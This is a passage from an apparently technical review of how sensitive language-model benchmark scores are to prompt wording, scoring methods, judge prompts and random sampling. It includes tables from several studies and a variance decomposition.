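A company that puts thousands of questions through one template can accept changes in individual answers, because the gains and losses cancel out. Someone with a single medical or legal question gets only one answer, and they can't try several wordings and keep the best because they don't know the right answer. The per-question worst case measures how badly such a person might fare.

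### RobustAlpacaEval

Cao and colleagues built RobustAlpacaEval from 100 open-ended requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people then revised them to keep the meaning and make them read naturally. Turning one version into another takes about 72 word edits per 100 words on average.

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so the benchmark uses a win rate. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with its own and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. A score of 50% means the two are equally good. A usable answer can still score low against a better one, so a worst score of 9% doesn't mean that 91% of the answers are wrong. GPT-4 Turbo may also favour its own answers.

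For each request, Cao and colleagues took the lowest, average and highest score over the eleven versions, then averaged each figure over all requests.

| Model | Original wording | Worst | Average | Best | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 16.3 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 36.6 | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT | 17.5 | 5.4 | 20.0 | 39.9 | 12.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6 | 4.2 | 21.8 | 45.3 | 14.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.6 | 5.4 | 19.5 | 43.5 | 13.3 |
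| Llama 2 13B | 27.5 | 4.8 | 24.0 | 52.1 | 16.3 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.6 | 8.7 | 31.0 | 62.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.2 | 9.38 | 29.18 | 54.86 | 15.61 |

Llama 2 70B slightly beat GPT-4 Turbo with its best wordings but lost to it nearly every time with its worst. Mistral 7B scored 7 points higher than ChatGPT on the original wordings, but its worst score was lower than ChatGPT's.

In one example, Llama 2 7B had to judge whether an email was spam from its subject line, "Dermatologists don't like her!" It answered that it probably was and scored 99%. When a paraphrase asked it to examine the "email topic" instead, it answered that the email was not spam and scored 0.05%. On a yes-or-no question like this, rewording can move an almost undecided model's score from one end of the scale to the other.

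Larger models scored higher on average but were not more stable. From the smallest Llama 2 model to the largest, the standard deviation rose from 13.3 to 15.6 points, and it rose even more between the two Gemma models. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger models, because if a model loses to GPT-4 Turbo with almost any wording, its score has little room to vary. The worst score improved with size, from 5.4% for Llama 2 7B to 9.4% for the 70B version.

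### Attempts to predict the worst prompt

If bad wordings had recognisable features, a program could detect them and suggest a change. Cao and colleagues first checked whether the same wordings were bad for every model. The three Llama 2 models had the same worst wording on only 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models on 13%. Random choice among eleven wordings would give about 0.8% for three models and 9% for two, so both results are close to chance.

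They also ranked the eleven versions by score for each model and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's $W$. It was 0.238 across all seven models, 0.443 across the Llama models and 0.548 across the Gemma models. They conclude that rankings agree more within a model family.

However, $W$ tends to be higher when it compares fewer rankings. For $m$ models with random rankings, its expected value is $1/m$, which is already 0.5 for two models. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of models doesn't have this problem, and it follows directly from $W$ if there are no ties:

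$$\bar\rho=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}.$$

Cao and colleagues report only the first column of figures below. The other two follow from $W$ and the number of models.

| Models compared | Kendall's $W$ | $W$ expected by chance | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gemma models | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 |
| Three Llama 2 models | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 |
| Gemma, Llama and Mistral, 7B each | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.10 |
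| All seven | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 |

Most of the apparent effect of sharing a model family disappears. A wording that works well for one model is slightly more likely to work well for another, and only a little more so when the two are from the same family.

Cao and colleagues then looked for signs within each model:

- **Perplexity**, which measures how improbable a model finds a text. An earlier study had found that models do better with prompts they find probable. Here the correlation with the score was weak in about 45% of requests, and the others divided almost evenly between positive and negative. With only eleven versions per request, unrelated numbers would often produce a moderate correlation too.
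- **The least probable words in the prompt**, a measure that researchers use to detect text from a model's training data. It correlated weakly with the score, and the result was not statistically significant.
- **Internal state.** Cao and colleagues trained a small neural network to pick the better of two wordings from the numbers that the model computes while reading them. Its accuracy was close to 50%, the result of guessing. Sclar and colleagues could identify a prompt's format from similar numbers almost perfectly, so it is evidently much easier to detect how a prompt looks than how well it will work.
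- **The model's own opinion.** They showed the model two wordings, in both orders, and asked which would lead it to give a better answer. When one was the best version and the other the worst, Llama 2 70B chose correctly 58.92% of the time. The two smaller Llama models and ChatGPT scored between 49.7% and 51%.

Fu and Barez (2025) report a more promising sign in *Same Question, Different Words*. They measured the distance between Llama 2 13B's internal states for each original request and for its worst paraphrase. Across the 100 requests, larger distances tended to accompany larger losses in quality, with a correlation of 0.36.

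That is too weak to identify bad prompts reliably, and the test didn't involve predicting which of ten paraphrases would be the worst. Fu and Barez also found that the worst paraphrase was further from the original than two paraphrases typically were from each other. But GPT-4 wrote all the paraphrases, so they may resemble each other more than any of them resembles the original. A better test would compare the worst paraphrase's distance from the original with the distances of the other nine.

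### Attempts to raise the worst score

Cao and colleagues tried three remedies on the Llama 2 models. In self-rewriting, the model rewords each request as it prefers before answering. Voting combines all the versions of a request while the model writes a single answer. At each step, the software averages the probabilities for the next token over the set $X$ of versions:

$$P(y_t\mid X,y_{<t})=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

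Distillation trained the model to respond to one paraphrase of a request as it had responded to another. The training data covered about 10,000 requests and did not include correct answers.

| Worst score / average score | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 5.4 / 19.5 | 4.8 / 24.0 | 9.4 / 29.2 |
| Self-rewriting | 1.1 / 9.5 | 1.3 / 10.8 | 1.0 / 15.7 |
| Voting | 22.4 / 22.4 | 17.3 / 17.3 | 31.4 / 31.4 |
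| Distillation | 3.9 / 19.3 | 6.0 / 22.1 | 8.0 / 26.4 |

Self-rewriting roughly halved the average scores, and distillation made the models slightly more consistent but a little worse. Voting raised the 70B model's worst score by 21.98 points but took several times as much computation.

Most of that gain comes from the way the measure works. Voting produces one answer per request, so its worst, average and best scores are the same. Answering one randomly chosen version of each request would also produce a single answer, with an expected score of 29.18%. This would raise the "worst" score by 19.8 points without improving any answer. Voting is better compared with the original average. It scored 2.2 points above that average for the 70B model and 2.8 points above for the 7B model, but 6.7 points below for the 13B model.

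Voting would still help a person who typed the worst version. Answering a random paraphrase of their request would provide most of the same benefit with much less computation, but it would give a worse answer to someone who had typed the best version.

Fu and Barez tried to make the model itself more robust. Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing, changes the model's internal representation of a request instead of its words, and alternates between two steps:

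1. Keep the model fixed and find the largest change $\delta$ that barely affects its loss on the desired response:

$$\max_\delta\|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\mathcal J_\delta-\mathcal J_0|\le\epsilon.$$

Here $\mathcal J_0$ is the loss without the change, $\mathcal J_\delta$ is the loss with it, and $\epsilon$ is the permitted difference. The limit is meant to preserve the request's meaning.

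2. Keep $\delta$ fixed and train the model to give the desired response despite the change.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method raised the worst score on RobustAlpacaEval from 1.4% to 2.0% for Llama 3 8B and from 0.01% to 1.6% for Mistral 7B. These differences are too small to be convincing. Another table in the same paper lists a worst score of 5.0% for Llama 3 8B with the same method, so the two results differ by more than the reported gain. The worst score is also not much use for comparing models when nearly every request has at least one version that scores close to zero.

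### The worst score depends on the number of wordings

Cao and colleagues call the worst score a lower bound on performance, but a twelfth version of a request could always score lower than the first eleven. To see how much the number of versions matters, they recalculated Llama 2 70B's scores for every possible subset of the eleven. If $s_{(1)}\le\dots\le s_{(11)}$ are the scores on one request from lowest to highest, the average minimum over all subsets of size $n$ is

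$$\sum_{r=1}^{12-n}\frac{\binom{11-r}{n-1}}{\binom{11}{n}}\,s_{(r)}.$$

The fraction is the share of subsets in which the $r$-th lowest score is the minimum. Researchers can use the same calculation, with 11 replaced by the number of versions tested, to compare a benchmark with eleven versions per question to one with five.

The last column below, which is not from the paper, gives the gap expected for independent draws from a bell curve with the model's standard deviation of 15.61 points. For eleven draws, the expected gap is about 3.17 standard deviations.

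| Versions per request | Worst | Best | Gap | Gap expected from a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.18 | 29.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 21.01 | 37.34 | 16.33 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 17.48 | 41.97 | 24.49 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 13.95 | 47.55 | 33.60 | 36.3 |
| 8 | 11.19 | 52.18 | 40.99 | 44.4 |
| 11 | 9.38 | 54.86 | 45.48 | 49.5 |

The same model's worst score, computed from the same answers, is 21% with two versions of each prompt and 9% with eleven. Cao and colleagues consider ten paraphrases enough because the worst score falls more slowly as versions are added. But the eleventh version still lowered it by 0.55 points. If the decline continued to slow at the same rate, doubling the number of versions to 22 would lower the score by about four more points.

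The bell curve predicts a gap close to the observed one at every size. A 45-point gap is roughly what ordinary variation produces between the highest and lowest of eleven scores, so it need not mean that some wordings were disastrous for the model. The calculation doesn't show whether the variation comes from the wording, randomness in the replies or inconsistency in the judge.

### How much of the gap could be chance

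The obvious check is to send the same wording eleven times and measure the gap between the best and worst replies. Cao and colleagues don't report doing this or give error bars.

The closest substitute is *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2025), in which Song, Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to models many times with random sampling switched on. One of their tests was AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 requests of the kind RobustAlpacaEval uses. Llama 3 8B averaged 29.2% over 16 runs, almost the same as Llama 2 70B's average over different wordings. The best complete run beat the worst by only 2.8 points, but picking the best of the 16 replies to each request raised the score to 41.2%.

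Repeating the same prompt therefore raised the best case by 12 points, compared with 25.7 points for Cao and colleagues' eleven wordings. This suggests chance can produce a substantial part of such a gap, but probably not all of it. The comparison is rough, because the models and requests differ and AlpacaEval 2 adjusts its win rates for the length of the answers. Cao and colleagues' models may also have answered with less randomness, in which case chance would explain less of their gap.

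Repetition had a much larger effect on questions with definite answers. Llama 3 8B averaged 64.4% on school mathematics over 128 runs, but it answered 98.3% of the questions correctly at least once. Song and colleagues don't report the corresponding worst case, which is how many questions the model answered correctly in every run.

Chance could also explain why nobody has managed to predict the worst prompt. If a wording came last mainly because the model happened to give a poor reply, nobody could have predicted this from the wording, and other models would have no reason to do badly with it. The near-zero correlations between models fit this explanation, but they fit equally well if each model has its own systematic weaknesses.

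To tell whether the wording or chance caused a bad result, a tester could send every wording several times, pick the worst one using half the replies, and then score it on the other half. If it still did badly, the wording would be the cause. Li and colleagues used a similar check to show that some orders of few-shot examples really are better than others. The distinction also matters to users, because they can send the same prompt again if a bad answer was due to chance.

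### Results on newer models

Faghih and colleagues removed most of this uncertainty by switching off random sampling. They also used questions with definite answers, which are easier to judge than open-ended requests. The table shows their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns cover only the questions a model answered correctly in their original wording.

| Model | Correct in the original wording | Correct in every wording | Result varied between wordings | Usual result was not correct |
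|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 25.0% | 33.9% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.7% | 8.4% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 7.6% | 60.4% | 31.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 2.1% | 78.7% | 41.5% |

Of the questions GPT-4.1 answered correctly, it missed about a third under at least one rewording, but only about one in nine under most rewordings. A user who rewords one of these questions will therefore usually get a correct answer again, even though worst-case accuracy looks poor.

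Some of these failures are also fairly harmless, because the models could decline to answer, which counts as not correct. GPT-4o was less accurate on the reworded questions, but it declined 63.6% of them, compared with 55.8% of the originals, and its share of incorrect answers fell from 24.4% to 19.1%.

Worst-case scores are particularly vulnerable to paraphrases that change a question's meaning, because a single one is enough to make the question count as a failure. If 3% of paraphrases changed the meaning, a set of ten would contain at least one of them about 26% of the time, but the average score would hardly change. Faghih and colleagues repeated their analysis of school mathematics after a second, newer model had also checked the paraphrases. The gap between the best and worst cases remained substantial, so bad paraphrases don't account for most of it.

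Their results on model size differ from those of Cao and colleagues. Among six Qwen 3 models, the larger ones were generally more consistent, and so were models that reasoned before answering. On school mathematics, the most common result across all wordings differed from the result on the original wording for 17.7% of questions with the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 4.1% with the 32-billion-parameter model. On SimpleQA, the largest model was less consistent than the smallest, but the smallest declined to answer 90% of the questions, which left few answers that could vary.

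Faghih and colleagues also found that worst-case accuracy falls furthest below ordinary accuracy in models of moderate ability. The gap is smaller for very weak models, which have few correct answers to lose, and for very strong ones, which rarely fail. This may explain the disagreement about model size. The Llama 2 models all scored well below GPT-4 Turbo, in a range where more capable models may still be less stable, while the larger Qwen models already scored close to the top on school mathematics.

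*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) likewise found no reliable benefit from model size, although it measured the spread between templates rather than the worst case for each question. It tested ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters on five benchmarks. The correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47. On film reviews, the spread was 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and 50 points for Mistral 7B.

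With ten models, even a correlation of 0.47 could easily be due to chance, so these results don't rule out a moderate effect of size. One of the four prompts in each comparison also included solved examples, which give the model extra information. The results do show that a small model can be much more stable than one twice its size.

### Alternatives to the minimum

The worst score across a set of equivalent prompts is easier to interpret as an estimate of a percentile than as a lower limit. If someone writes a twelfth version of a prompt in the same way as the first eleven, and there are no ties, each of the twelve is equally likely to score lowest. The new version therefore has a 1 in 12 chance of scoring below the previous minimum. On average, the worst of eleven corresponds to about the 8th percentile of possible wordings, and the worst of 100 to about the 1st.

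The minimum score keeps falling as testers add wordings, even though the model hasn't changed. With a fixed percentile, more wordings make the estimate more precise without pushing it steadily in one direction.

The PromptEval method of Polo and colleagues estimates percentiles of performance across prompt templates, but only for accuracy averaged over a dataset. A template at the 5th percentile might lower accuracy only from 80% to 74%, even if every question has some wording that makes the model fail.

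A person with one question needs a percentile for each question, which takes more testing to estimate. Reaching the 5th percentile takes about 19 wordings per question. An estimate from so few would be imprecise for any one question, but averaging over many questions would reduce the imprecision. A tester would also have to run each wording several times and use its average score, because random variation between runs would otherwise lower the result. RobustAlpacaEval's paraphrases could support such a test at roughly the 10th percentile.

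The per-question variance that Sadrieh recommends changes little when a tester adds more templates, unlike the minimum. He compares the spread with the average gap between the best and worst score on each question:

$$\max_j A_j-\min_j A_j\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_i\Bigl(\max_j s_{ij}-\min_j s_{ij}\Bigr).$$

The left side can't be larger than the right, because the right side uses the best and worst template for each question. In Sadrieh's tests, an average of 54% of the gap on individual questions was missing from the spread. That share measures how much the best template varies from question to question, but random variation in the replies would also increase it.

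Like the PromptSensiScore, the per-question variance is zero for a model that always fails. Sadrieh therefore also reports the variance over only the set $J$ of questions that the model answers correctly under at least one template:

$$\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{i\in J}\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_{ij}-\bar s_i)^2,$$

where $\bar s_i$ is the average score on question $i$ over the $n$ templates. This correction brings back some dependence on the number of templates, since each new one gives the model another chance to answer a hard question correctly and add it to the set. Variance also treats an unusually good answer the same as an unusually bad one, so it suits a developer who wants consistent behaviour better than a user who mainly wants to avoid a bad answer.

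## How the scoring method affects measured sensitivity

A model can score lower on a reworded prompt because its answers are worse or because the scoring program marks right answers as wrong. Scoring errors occur when a new template changes how the model phrases its answer and the program doesn't recognise the new phrasing. Hua and colleagues argue that these errors account for much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies.

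One example comes from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. The correct answer is "50 years", and the model replies "Fifty years". The usual scoring rule ignores capitals, punctuation and articles, then counts the words the two answers share. Only "years" matches, so the reply gets 0.5 out of 1. If one template leads a model to write numbers as digits and another leads it to spell them out, its score on such questions halves without any change in meaning.

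Probability ranking can fail in a different way, because it ignores the written reply. Five of the twelve templates that Hua and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions ask for a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will begin its reply with "I", so if the scorer compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token, it is ranking tokens that would not appear in that position.

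In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) had already measured how often the two methods disagree. They told four instruction-tuned models to answer MMLU questions with a single letter, then compared the most probable letter with the letter in the written answer. The letters differed on 10% of questions for Mistral 7B, 35% for Llama 2 13B, 51% for Llama 2 7B and 57% for Gemma 7B, which usually began its replies with the word "Answer". Gemma scored 30.2% by probability ranking and 50.8% by its written answers. Llama 2 7B refused to answer any of the 895 questions about moral scenarios, but probability ranking still produced an answer for each. *My Answer is C* (2024) also found that first-token scoring is more sensitive to a prompt's format than the written answers are.

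### Scoring the same models in two ways

Hua and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models: four small open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used twelve prompt templates, which GPT-4o wrote by paraphrasing the original prompts, and turned off random sampling to limit noise. On six benchmarks, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each reply matched the correct answer. Where possible, they also used conventional scoring, which ranks the options by probability for multiple-choice questions and applies fixed rules to written answers.

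The contrast was greatest on ARC-Challenge. Under probability ranking, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, it averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. This average was about as high as the best result under probability ranking, which suggests that the bad templates interfered with the scoring and didn't affect the model's knowledge of science.

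The paper also gives a range of 17 points for Gemma-2 under the judge. This must be an error, perhaps for 1.7, because twelve scores with a range of 17 points have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.

Switching to the judge lowered the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.9% even with Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, so newer models are not the reason for the improvement.

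The judge also made the ranking of models more consistent. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between rankings under different templates.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
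| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

The first three rows compare only the four open models in the middle columns, because the commercial models had no probability-ranking scores. For these rows, the last column gives too favourable a picture. Suppose that the three commercial models always took the top three places on GPQA. Adding them would raise the correlation from 0.50 to 0.91 even if the open models kept changing places exactly as before:

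$$1-\frac{6\times10\,(1-0.50)}{7^3-7}\approx0.91.$$

The term $10\,(1-0.50)$ is the average sum of squared rank changes among the four open models. The observed 0.90 therefore mostly reflects the gap between weak and strong models. A tester choosing among those four small models would still get quite different rankings from different templates, even with a judge.

On MATH, fixed rules worked as well as the judge. The scoring program extracts the final answer the model marked, simplifies it and checks whether it equals the correct one. A scorer can therefore give stable results without being a language model, as long as it can recognise the same answer in different forms. However, the MATH templates were also very similar. They mostly swapped labels such as "Problem" and "Solution", and several differed only in their solved examples.

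Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, found that language models make systematic errors when extracting the chosen option from a reply. They also found that probability ranking agreed much better with human graders when the prompt specified the answer format than when it let the model write freely.

### Stable averages and changing answers

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all twelve templates. The answers came from Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice tests and GPT-4.1-mini for the others. The last column below gives Cohen's kappa for agreement between the judge and the students' majority verdict, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

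| Benchmark | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates | Agreement between judge and students |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 86% | 0.98 |
| OpenbookQA | 80% | 1.00 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% | 0.98 |
| NarrativeQA | 66% | 0.67 |
| MATH | 68% | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 88% | 0.98 |

The judge was reliable on most of the benchmarks. It was least reliable on NarrativeQA, where the students also disagreed with each other most.

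The middle column is less favourable to the paper's conclusion. For 48% of the GPQA questions, Gemma-2 answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. People marked these answers, so rigid scoring can't explain the changes. Such changes can cancel out in the average, as in the table of four questions and three prompts in the first section.

That 48% is a worst-case kind of figure, since one different result among twelve is enough to count. The paper's numbers also put limits on how often two randomly chosen templates disagree, which is the PromptSensiScore of Zhuo and colleagues. Hua and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among many raters, with the templates in the role of raters. If $D$ is the share of template pairs that disagree and $p$ is the overall accuracy, then

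$$\kappa=1-\frac{D}{2p(1-p)}.$$

For GPQA, $\kappa$ is 0.67 and $2p(1-p)$ can't exceed one half, so $D$ is at most 0.16. It is at least 0.08, because a question whose result varies at all produces a disagreement in at least 11 of its 66 pairs of templates. Switching templates would therefore change the result on roughly one GPQA question in six to twelve. On ARC-Challenge, assuming the usual accuracy of 90%, it would change the result on about one question in 24.

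The 88% consistency for SimpleQA may mostly reflect questions that GPT-4.1 mini got wrong every time. Faghih and colleagues found that it answered only 15.7% of these questions correctly in their original wording. If its accuracy was similar here, the 12% of results that varied is large compared with the share it could answer at all.

The templates also covered only some of the changes users make. They varied the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the form of answer requested, but kept the exact words of each question. For SimpleQA, they only added a sentence before the question, such as "Channel your inner detective". The study therefore didn't test typos, paraphrased questions or new orders of options.

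### Judges are sensitive to their own prompts

Polo and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o-mini showed that a model judge's verdicts can depend on the wording of its own prompt. Replying to Hua and colleagues, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) argue in *JudgeSense* that if a judge replaces a rigid scoring rule, researchers also need to know how sensitive the judge is to its prompt.

Twenty-five judges received 880 items from four tasks: deciding whether a statement was true, rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses. Each item came with two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

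A judge can also change its verdict when it receives the same prompt twice. The researchers therefore sent every prompt again unchanged and measured

$$\text{agreement lost}=\text{agreement on identical prompts}-\text{agreement on reworded prompts}.$$

Subtracting a judge's agreement on reworded prompts from its agreement on identical repeats can make an erratic judge look robust. DeepSeek V4 Flash, on one provider's servers, gave the same coherence rating on 63.0% of repeats and 62.8% of rewordings, a loss of only 0.2 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded from their averages any result where a judge gave the same rating on fewer than 90% of identical repeats.

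In the remaining results, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for preference and 3.4 for relevance. After accounting for similarity between models from the same company, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above 2 points, the smallest loss the researchers considered important. The table shows how much individual judges differed.

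| Judge | Factual accuracy, identical prompt | Factual accuracy, reworded | Coherence, identical prompt | Coherence, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% | 90.2% | 84.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 95.6% | 99.8% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 89.6% | 98.6% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% | 100% | 66.8% |

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ratings to switch between. Most changes were one point on that scale. Reducing the ratings to high or low cut the average loss from 18.1 to 7.4 points.

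Scoring errors can affect this kind of study too. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one instruction asked whether a response contained errors, while others asked whether it was accurate. A consistent judge would give opposite answers to these questions, but the scoring program counted those answers as inconsistent. They removed such instructions from the new version, but nobody independently checked that the remaining pairs ask for exactly the same judgement.

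These results don't overturn Hua and colleagues' findings on ARC-Challenge. Their judge had the correct answer in its prompt and only had to compare it with the reply, which is easier than deciding from memory whether a statement is true. The judge's instructions also stayed the same for all twelve templates of a benchmark, so sensitivity to those instructions couldn't create differences between templates. That sensitivity could still make scores hard to compare between laboratories that use different judge prompts.

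The greater risk for Hua's method is that the wording of the replies changes between templates, and the judge may mark some wordings more harshly. *JudgeSense* doesn't test this, because it keeps the judged text the same. Hua and colleagues' comparison of judges gives slight evidence of it. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation across templates of 0.5 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but 2.0 points with Gemini itself as the judge. If both judges marked the same replies, the extra variation came from the judging. The Gemini judge could have produced it by marking the replies to just one template 7 to 9 points too low. For the other six models, the two judges gave very similar results.

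Judges that must choose the better of two answers, with no correct answer to consult, seem less dependable. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 requests under eight versions of the judge's instructions. Repeating the default version changed the outcome on 21.2% of requests, though the total score moved by only about a point. Another version, edited more heavily than a paraphrase, asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. It changed the outcome on a further 28.2% of requests and lowered the score by 4.09 points.

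In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two prompts that it treats as equivalent, though only one asked for step-by-step judging. The answer GPT-4o-mini usually preferred was the same under both prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's was the same on seven. Repeated runs also matter when comparing judges. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), Qwen and Gemma 3 swapped places in a ranking by prompt sensitivity after a correction for variation between identical calls.

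### Which earlier findings this weakens

Hua and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to studies that used rigid scoring on instruction-tuned models and tested prompt changes that affect the form of the answer. Two likely examples are the large spread in GPT-4o's scores across separator characters and the formats in which instruction-tuned Falcon rarely gave a valid answer. But a reply that matches no allowed answer may also be nonsense or a refusal, so only rereading the replies would show how many were correct.

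Part of the preference for certain option letters also comes from the scoring method. Wang and colleagues shuffled the options several times and measured the entropy of each model's choices, which is 0 if the model always picks the same answer text.

| Entropy after shuffling the options | Probability ranking | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.96 | 0.62 |
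| Gemma 7B | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Scoring the written answers instead of the first token removed about a third of the inconsistency in three models. It removed none in Mistral, whose first token usually matched its written answer. For Gemma and Llama 2 7B, the written answers also showed less bias towards particular letters than probabilities corrected with PriDe. Option order still affected every model, though earlier results overstated its effect for some.

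The argument has little bearing on models without instruction tuning, such as the original GPT-3 and most of the models Voronov and colleagues tested. Such models often don't answer a question in a usable form, so testers have good reason to compare the probabilities the models assign to the possible answers instead. Hua and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models.

String matching also can't explain findings from studies that already scored answers by their meaning. Cao and colleagues' benchmark of paraphrased requests used a model to judge answers. SimpleQA has no standard rule-based scorer, so string matching is an unlikely explanation for GPT-4.1's changing results there. The proofs in which PaLM 2-L invented facts were wrong regardless of their wording.

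A correct answer in the wrong format can still cause problems in practice. If a company's software accepts only the word "positive" or "negative", it will fail when a template makes the model reply "The review is favourable". A strict scoring rule suits that company better, because a lenient judge would mark the reply as correct.

Edits that Hua and colleagues didn't test can still lower stronger models' scores. *Brittlebench* asked models to reply with an answer letter on six multiple-choice tests. The table shows the loss in points from the most damaging edit of each kind, averaged over the tests.

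| Model | Typos, split words and similar | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm to models other than GPT-5, which is consistent with Hua and colleagues' view that modern models handle rewording well. Every model lost at least 6 points when words were damaged. Scoring may explain some of the other losses, such as Llama's 21.6 points, if extra quotation marks or line breaks led the model to answer in an unexpected form. That explanation is less convincing for typos, because they don't add an instruction to present the answer differently.

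## Prompt effects, question difficulty and random sampling

When a model changes its answer after a prompt edit, the edit may not be the cause, because the model might also give different answers to the same prompt. A tester therefore needs to know how often answers change without any edit.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how a test for bias can mislead without a comparison. They tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions about patients. Swapping each patient's gender changed the answer on 14.9% of the questions, which on its own would suggest gender bias, but paraphrasing one sentence in each question instead changed the answer on 14.1%.

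They also reanalysed an earlier study that had found effects of gender and writing style on models' treatment decisions. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than harmless edits, and about six would be expected to by chance at the usual 5% threshold. However, when models had to match biographies to occupations, gender had a clear effect in a consistent direction, beyond that of harmless edits.

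The 14.1% for paraphrases also needs to be compared with how often answers change when the prompt stays the same. A model that gives its usual answer to each question 92% of the time would give different answers to about 15% of questions if it saw each one twice. In their reanalysis, Yang and colleagues also measured this variation by sending unchanged prompts repeatedly.

Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens, and testers often set it to zero to try to avoid the problem. This amounts to greedy decoding, but replies can still vary. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure produced standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine points at temperature zero.

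### Splitting the variance into three parts

Let $p_{ij}$ be the chance that a model answers question $i$ correctly under prompt $j$, and let $\bar p_i$ be its average over the $n$ prompts. If the overall accuracy on $N$ questions is $\bar p$, the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. It has three parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i(\bar p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{question difficulty}}+\underbrace{\frac1{Nn}\sum_{i,j}(p_{ij}-\bar p_i)^2}_{\text{prompt version}}+\underbrace{\frac1{Nn}\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}_{\text{repeated runs}}.$$

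To check this, let $A$ be the average of $p_{ij}^2$ over all questions and prompts, and $B$ the average of $\bar p_i^2$ over questions. The three parts then equal $B-\bar p^2$, $A-B$ and $\bar p-A$. They add up to $\bar p-\bar p^2$, the total.

A tester who runs each prompt only once doesn't know $p_{ij}$ and has only the result $s_{ij}$, which is 1 or 0. Putting $s_{ij}$ into the formula makes the third part zero, and only two parts remain:

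$$\bar s(1-\bar s)=\frac1N\sum_i(\bar s_i-\bar s)^2+\frac1N\sum_i\bar s_i(1-\bar s_i).$$

In the table of four questions and three prompts in the first section, the overall accuracy is 0.75, so the total variance is 0.1875. Question 1 has an average of 1, and the other three have an average of two thirds:

$$\text{between questions}=\frac{(1-0.75)^2+3\left(\frac23-0.75\right)^2}{4}\approx0.0208,$$

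$$\text{within questions}=\frac{0+3\times\frac23\times\frac13}{4}\approx0.1667.$$

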